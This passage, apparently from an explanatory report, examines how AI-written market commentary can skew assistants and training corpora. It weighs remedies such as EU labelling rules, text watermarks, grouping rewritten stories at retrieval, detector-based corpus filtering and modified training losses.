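| The same summary, if AI changes its substance after the editor approves it | Yes | Yes |
| An assistant's private answer to one user | Yes | No |
| A private investor's AI-written forum post | Yes | No |
| Messages between trading agents that no person reads | No | No |

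The exception for edited text matters most to newspapers. A publisher can omit the label if a person has examined the substance of the text, including its facts, and someone is legally responsible for publishing it. A spelling check or a review by a second AI system isn't enough. A missing label therefore doesn't show that a person wrote the article.

The exception for private investors exempts posts like those on WallStreetBets from labeling, though AI posts influenced the discussion there more than human ones did. A site could also argue that an 11% rise at a small maker of surgical instruments isn't a matter of public debate. Where a label does appear, the recap is just as bullish, and nobody seems to have tested whether investors trade less on labeled commentary.

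### How a text watermark works

Most of the large Western developers have signed a voluntary code of practice on marking. The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on its list.

According to IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, the code relies mainly on signed metadata, a tamper-evident record attached to a file, and on watermarks hidden in the content itself. Metadata works for a PDF but is lost when someone pastes a paragraph into a web page, so a recap on a website depends on the watermark.

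Kirchenbauer and colleagues described the best-known kind of text watermark in a 2023 paper. It works like this:

1. Before the model picks each word, the software combines the previous word with a secret key. It uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half.
2. The software makes every green word slightly more likely, and the model picks a word as usual.
3. Someone with the key can later reconstruct each split and count the green words in a text.

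If the text has *T* words and *G* of them are green, the test score is

*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

A person who doesn't know the key picks green words about half the time, so a 200-word recap by a human would have about 100 green words, give or take 7. If the watermark raises the green share to 70%, an AI recap of that length would have about 140, which gives a *z* of 5.7. About one human text in a hundred million would score that high.

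If another model rewrites the recap and leaves only 30% of the word pairs intact, those pairs are still 70% green, but the new ones are only 50% green. The total falls to about 112 and *z* to 1.7, and about one human text in twenty would score that high. Market recaps are hard to watermark even before rewriting, because they are short and full of names and numbers. A closing price has only one correct value, so the software can't replace it with a green one.

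A developer could recover some of the signal by testing a whole website together. Fifty rewritten recaps from one site would contain 10,000 words, about 5,600 of them green, giving a *z* of 12. The test should count each repeated phrase only once, because otherwise a stock phrase that happened to be green would make human writing look machine-generated.

Open models are a bigger gap, because the watermark is usually in the software that picks the words, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without the watermark. According to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026), the code's commitments apply to finished AI systems, and marking at the level of the underlying model is voluntary. Tools that detect AI text without a mark are also optional, because the code treats them as immature. A Mondaq summary of a draft of the code describes a fallback for text, in which the provider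 logs what its system writes and checks later queries against the log. This would catch exact copies more easily than rewrites.

Even a perfect mark would help only if developers checked for it when collecting training data. Article 50 is meant to inform people and doesn't require anyone to remove marked text from a training corpus. Checking is also laborious because each provider can run its own detector. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together.

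### Counting sources at retrieval

An assistant's search software can reduce the bias towards the recent trend without identifying who wrote each page. It mainly needs to detect when many pages repeat the same report.

Suppose a news agency reports that the hospital contract will be profitable for the instrument maker, and eleven websites publish AI rewrites of the story. The assistant finds all twelve, along with an analyst's note and a trade magazine article that independently conclude the company priced the contract too low to make money. Assume each independent source is right 70% of the time and both outcomes were initially equally likely.

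| What the assistant counts | Profitable | Unprofitable | Odds of a profit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every page | 12 | 2 | (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1 | 99.98% |
| Every independent report | 1 | 2 | 3 to 7 | 30% |

Counting the rewrites separately makes a doubtful contract look nearly certain. Even if the eleven websites did a little checking, so that the errors in the twelve articles had a correlation of 0.9 instead of 1, the articles would be equivalent to only 1.1 independent reports. A language model doesn't calculate odds like this, but the twelve similar articles still take up most of what it reads before it answers.

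Rewrites are harder to find than copies because they share few word sequences with the original. Software can compare meanings instead, but then it might also merge reports from two reporters who confirmed the same fact separately. Shared quotations are a better sign of copying, and shared mistakes are better still. If the agency wrote that the contract was worth $40 million and the company's filing gives $14 million, every article with the wrong figure probably comes from the agency's report. News aggregators such as Google News have grouped articles by event for years. AI developers rarely disclose whether their assistants group articles this way before weighing the sources.

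Dates need similar care, as the United Airlines case showed. An assistant could date a story by the earliest copy it can find, and ignore market news it can't date. It could also separate articles written before a price jump from those written afterwards, since the later ones mostly describe the jump.

Company filings and price data can replace much of the commentary. The filing gives the size of the contract, and a price feed reports the 11% rise once instead of twelve times. This would reduce repetition but might not reduce extrapolation, because GPT-4o extended recent trends even when it had only a table of returns. A rough estimate of the company's value would probably help more. In Ross and colleagues' simulated markets, agents that received such an estimate kept prices close to it.

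### Filtering the training corpus

Merging rewrites could also help at the next stage. Suppose a corpus contains fifty AI rewrites of the agency story and two independent articles by people, or 25 AI articles for each human one. If the developer keeps only one rewrite, the ratio falls to one AI article for every two human ones. In the earlier calculation, the final size of the accumulated lean was proportional to this ratio, so the lean would be fifty times smaller. The developer wouldn't have to delete any human writing or decide which articles AI wrote.

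Detectors do have to decide, and they make many mistakes when AI text is rare. SynthSentry, the batch-scoring tool by Myakala and colleagues, measures three things about each batch:

- how varied its vocabulary is
- how quickly rare phrases thin out
- how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is (they tend to agree more about AI text)

The tool compares these measurements with those of a sample written before generative AI was common. If the measures were uncorrelated, a batch that was 3, 2 and 1 standard deviations from the sample's average would score √(9 + 4 + 1), or about 3.7. The full formula also adjusts for correlations to avoid counting the same oddity twice. The developer then deletes the batches with the highest scores until the rest look normal.

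The tests so far are very small, as the researchers acknowledge. In 36 small collections with known amounts of artificial text, the score had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the true amount. Vocabulary alone did better, at 0.97. But the artificial text came from the researchers' own repetitive templates, which are much easier to spot than a fluent recap. In another test, the score ranked an AI document above a human one 82% to 96% of the time, depending on which model wrote it, and the largest of those models had only 135 million weights.

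The first version of the threshold flagged 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic documents, against a target of 5%. A better method of setting the threshold brought the rate to between 4% and 7% for every kind of text, including 5.6% for news. Most of the clean documents were templates, so results on real news could differ.

In the most useful test, the researchers mixed eight invented facts into a collection that was 70% artificial text, deleted the highest-scoring batches and trained a small model on the rest. The deletion brought no benefit because the artificial text had not measurably harmed the model's recall of the facts. When the researchers deleted 75% of the batches, they began to lose the facts too, and recall fell from 100% to 75% in one version and from 88% to 63% in the other.

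The same could happen to the instrument maker. Suppose people wrote 40 of the 100 articles about it and AI wrote 60, and a filter deletes 70% of the AI articles and 20% of the human ones. The AI share falls from 60% to 36%, but the corpus loses eight of the 40 articles that contained independent information. One of the eight could be the only note that doubted the contract. The losses may not be random. Myakala and colleagues warn that filters could wrongly remove writing by non-native speakers or in deliberately plain language, neither of which they tested.

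Computing time is another obstacle. On a single processor core, the three small models would need between 155 and 294 days to check a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and large corpora contain trillions. Using the models only on borderline batches cuts the time by about 62%. Graphics chips would probably cut it much further, but the researchers had none to test.

### Old archives and models with a fixed date

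A developer can avoid AI commentary almost entirely by using text from before 2022. Such archives are valuable as a reference, and SynthSentry requires one. But they lack newer information, such as a hospital contract signed in 2026, and they contain plenty of human trend-chasing. They can also include automated writing, since the Associated Press has published automated company earnings stories since 2014.

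Some finance researchers train models only on text up to a stated date, so that a model cannot "forecast" events already described in its training data. This also keeps out almost all AI commentary. The largest such model that Gao and colleagues mention in their study of memorised market outcomes has 4 billion weights and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, compared with about 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3. They also point out that training such models from scratch is expensive and ties a researcher to one design.

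These models would be most useful for measurement. A researcher could train one on text up to 2021 and another on text up to 2026, with the same design and amount of data, and give both the same unnamed price series. If the newer model put more weight on the latest return, that would be the first direct evidence for the training loop, although other changes in the web could also explain the difference. Running the Kodak test on days after the cutoff would check for leaks.

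### Changing what the model learns from

The last option is to keep the mixed text but change how the model learns from it. During training, each word adds a penalty of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct word. A word at 20% adds 1.61, and a word at 95% adds 0.05. *FORTIFAI* (Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) sets the penalty to zero for any word above 90%. Models give unusually high probabilities to text they wrote, so this rule should mostly skip their own phrases and leave more influence to less predictable ones.

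The researchers tested the rule, which they call truncated cross-entropy, on 1-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Training had six stages. After each one, the model rewrote all the earlier text and the researchers added a new portion of human text, so the human share fell from 100% to about a sixth. The model's recall of facts from the first portion fell below 75% between the first and second rewrites with ordinary training, but took three rewrites to fall that far with the new rule. The paper reports a 2.3-fold improvement in its abstract and a 1.7-fold improvement in its conclusion.

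The average scores across several tests are less impressive. These are for training on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Training text | Ordinary training | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Human only | 65.9% | 67.8% |
| Llama | After five rounds of rewriting | 59.4% | 61.1% |
| Gemma | Human only | 67.6% | 68.9% |
| Gemma | After five rounds of rewriting | 60.6% | 61.5% |

The new rule already performed better on purely human text, and its lead didn't grow as synthetic text accumulated, so it looks more like a slightly better way to train these models than a defence against collapse. On a second dataset, which added maths and common-sense questions, the rule's lead with Llama did grow, to 2.6 points. The choice of threshold also matters, because in a simulation with a bell curve, a threshold of 85% delayed the loss of variety, but 80% could make the variance grow out of control.

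For market commentary, the rule may act too late. If 60% of comments after a rally are bullish, the model isn't confident about the next one, and the rule has no effect. In the earlier example of models that exaggerate the majority view, the bullish share passes the 90% threshold only with the third model. The experiments also trained each model on its own output. A web crawl contains text from many companies' models, and a model may be less confident about phrases from other companies' models than about its own.

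### What developers and platforms already use

| Measure | Who reports using it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on AI text | Required in the EU, and many large developers have signed the code | Too new to judge |
| Removing near-copies and low-quality pages | Standard in large training runs, including Llama 3's | Works on near-copies but misses many rewrites |
| Banning AI articles | Seeking Alpha | The estimated AI share fell from 13.7% to about 3% |
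| Models with a fixed date | Finance researchers | Up to 4 billion weights |
| SynthSentry | Nobody outside its own paper, apparently | 37 batches in the main deletion test |
| Truncated cross-entropy | Nobody outside its own paper, apparently | Models with 1 billion weights |

Marks are meant to prevent deception, and deduplication mainly saves computing power. Neither of these widely used measures was designed to stop commentary from following trends. Fine-tuning acts directly on this tendency, but Gao and colleagues' version overcorrected. Grouping rewrites at retrieval is probably the easiest measure to add, and a developer could test it in a few weeks by asking an assistant the same questions about volatile stocks with and without the grouping.
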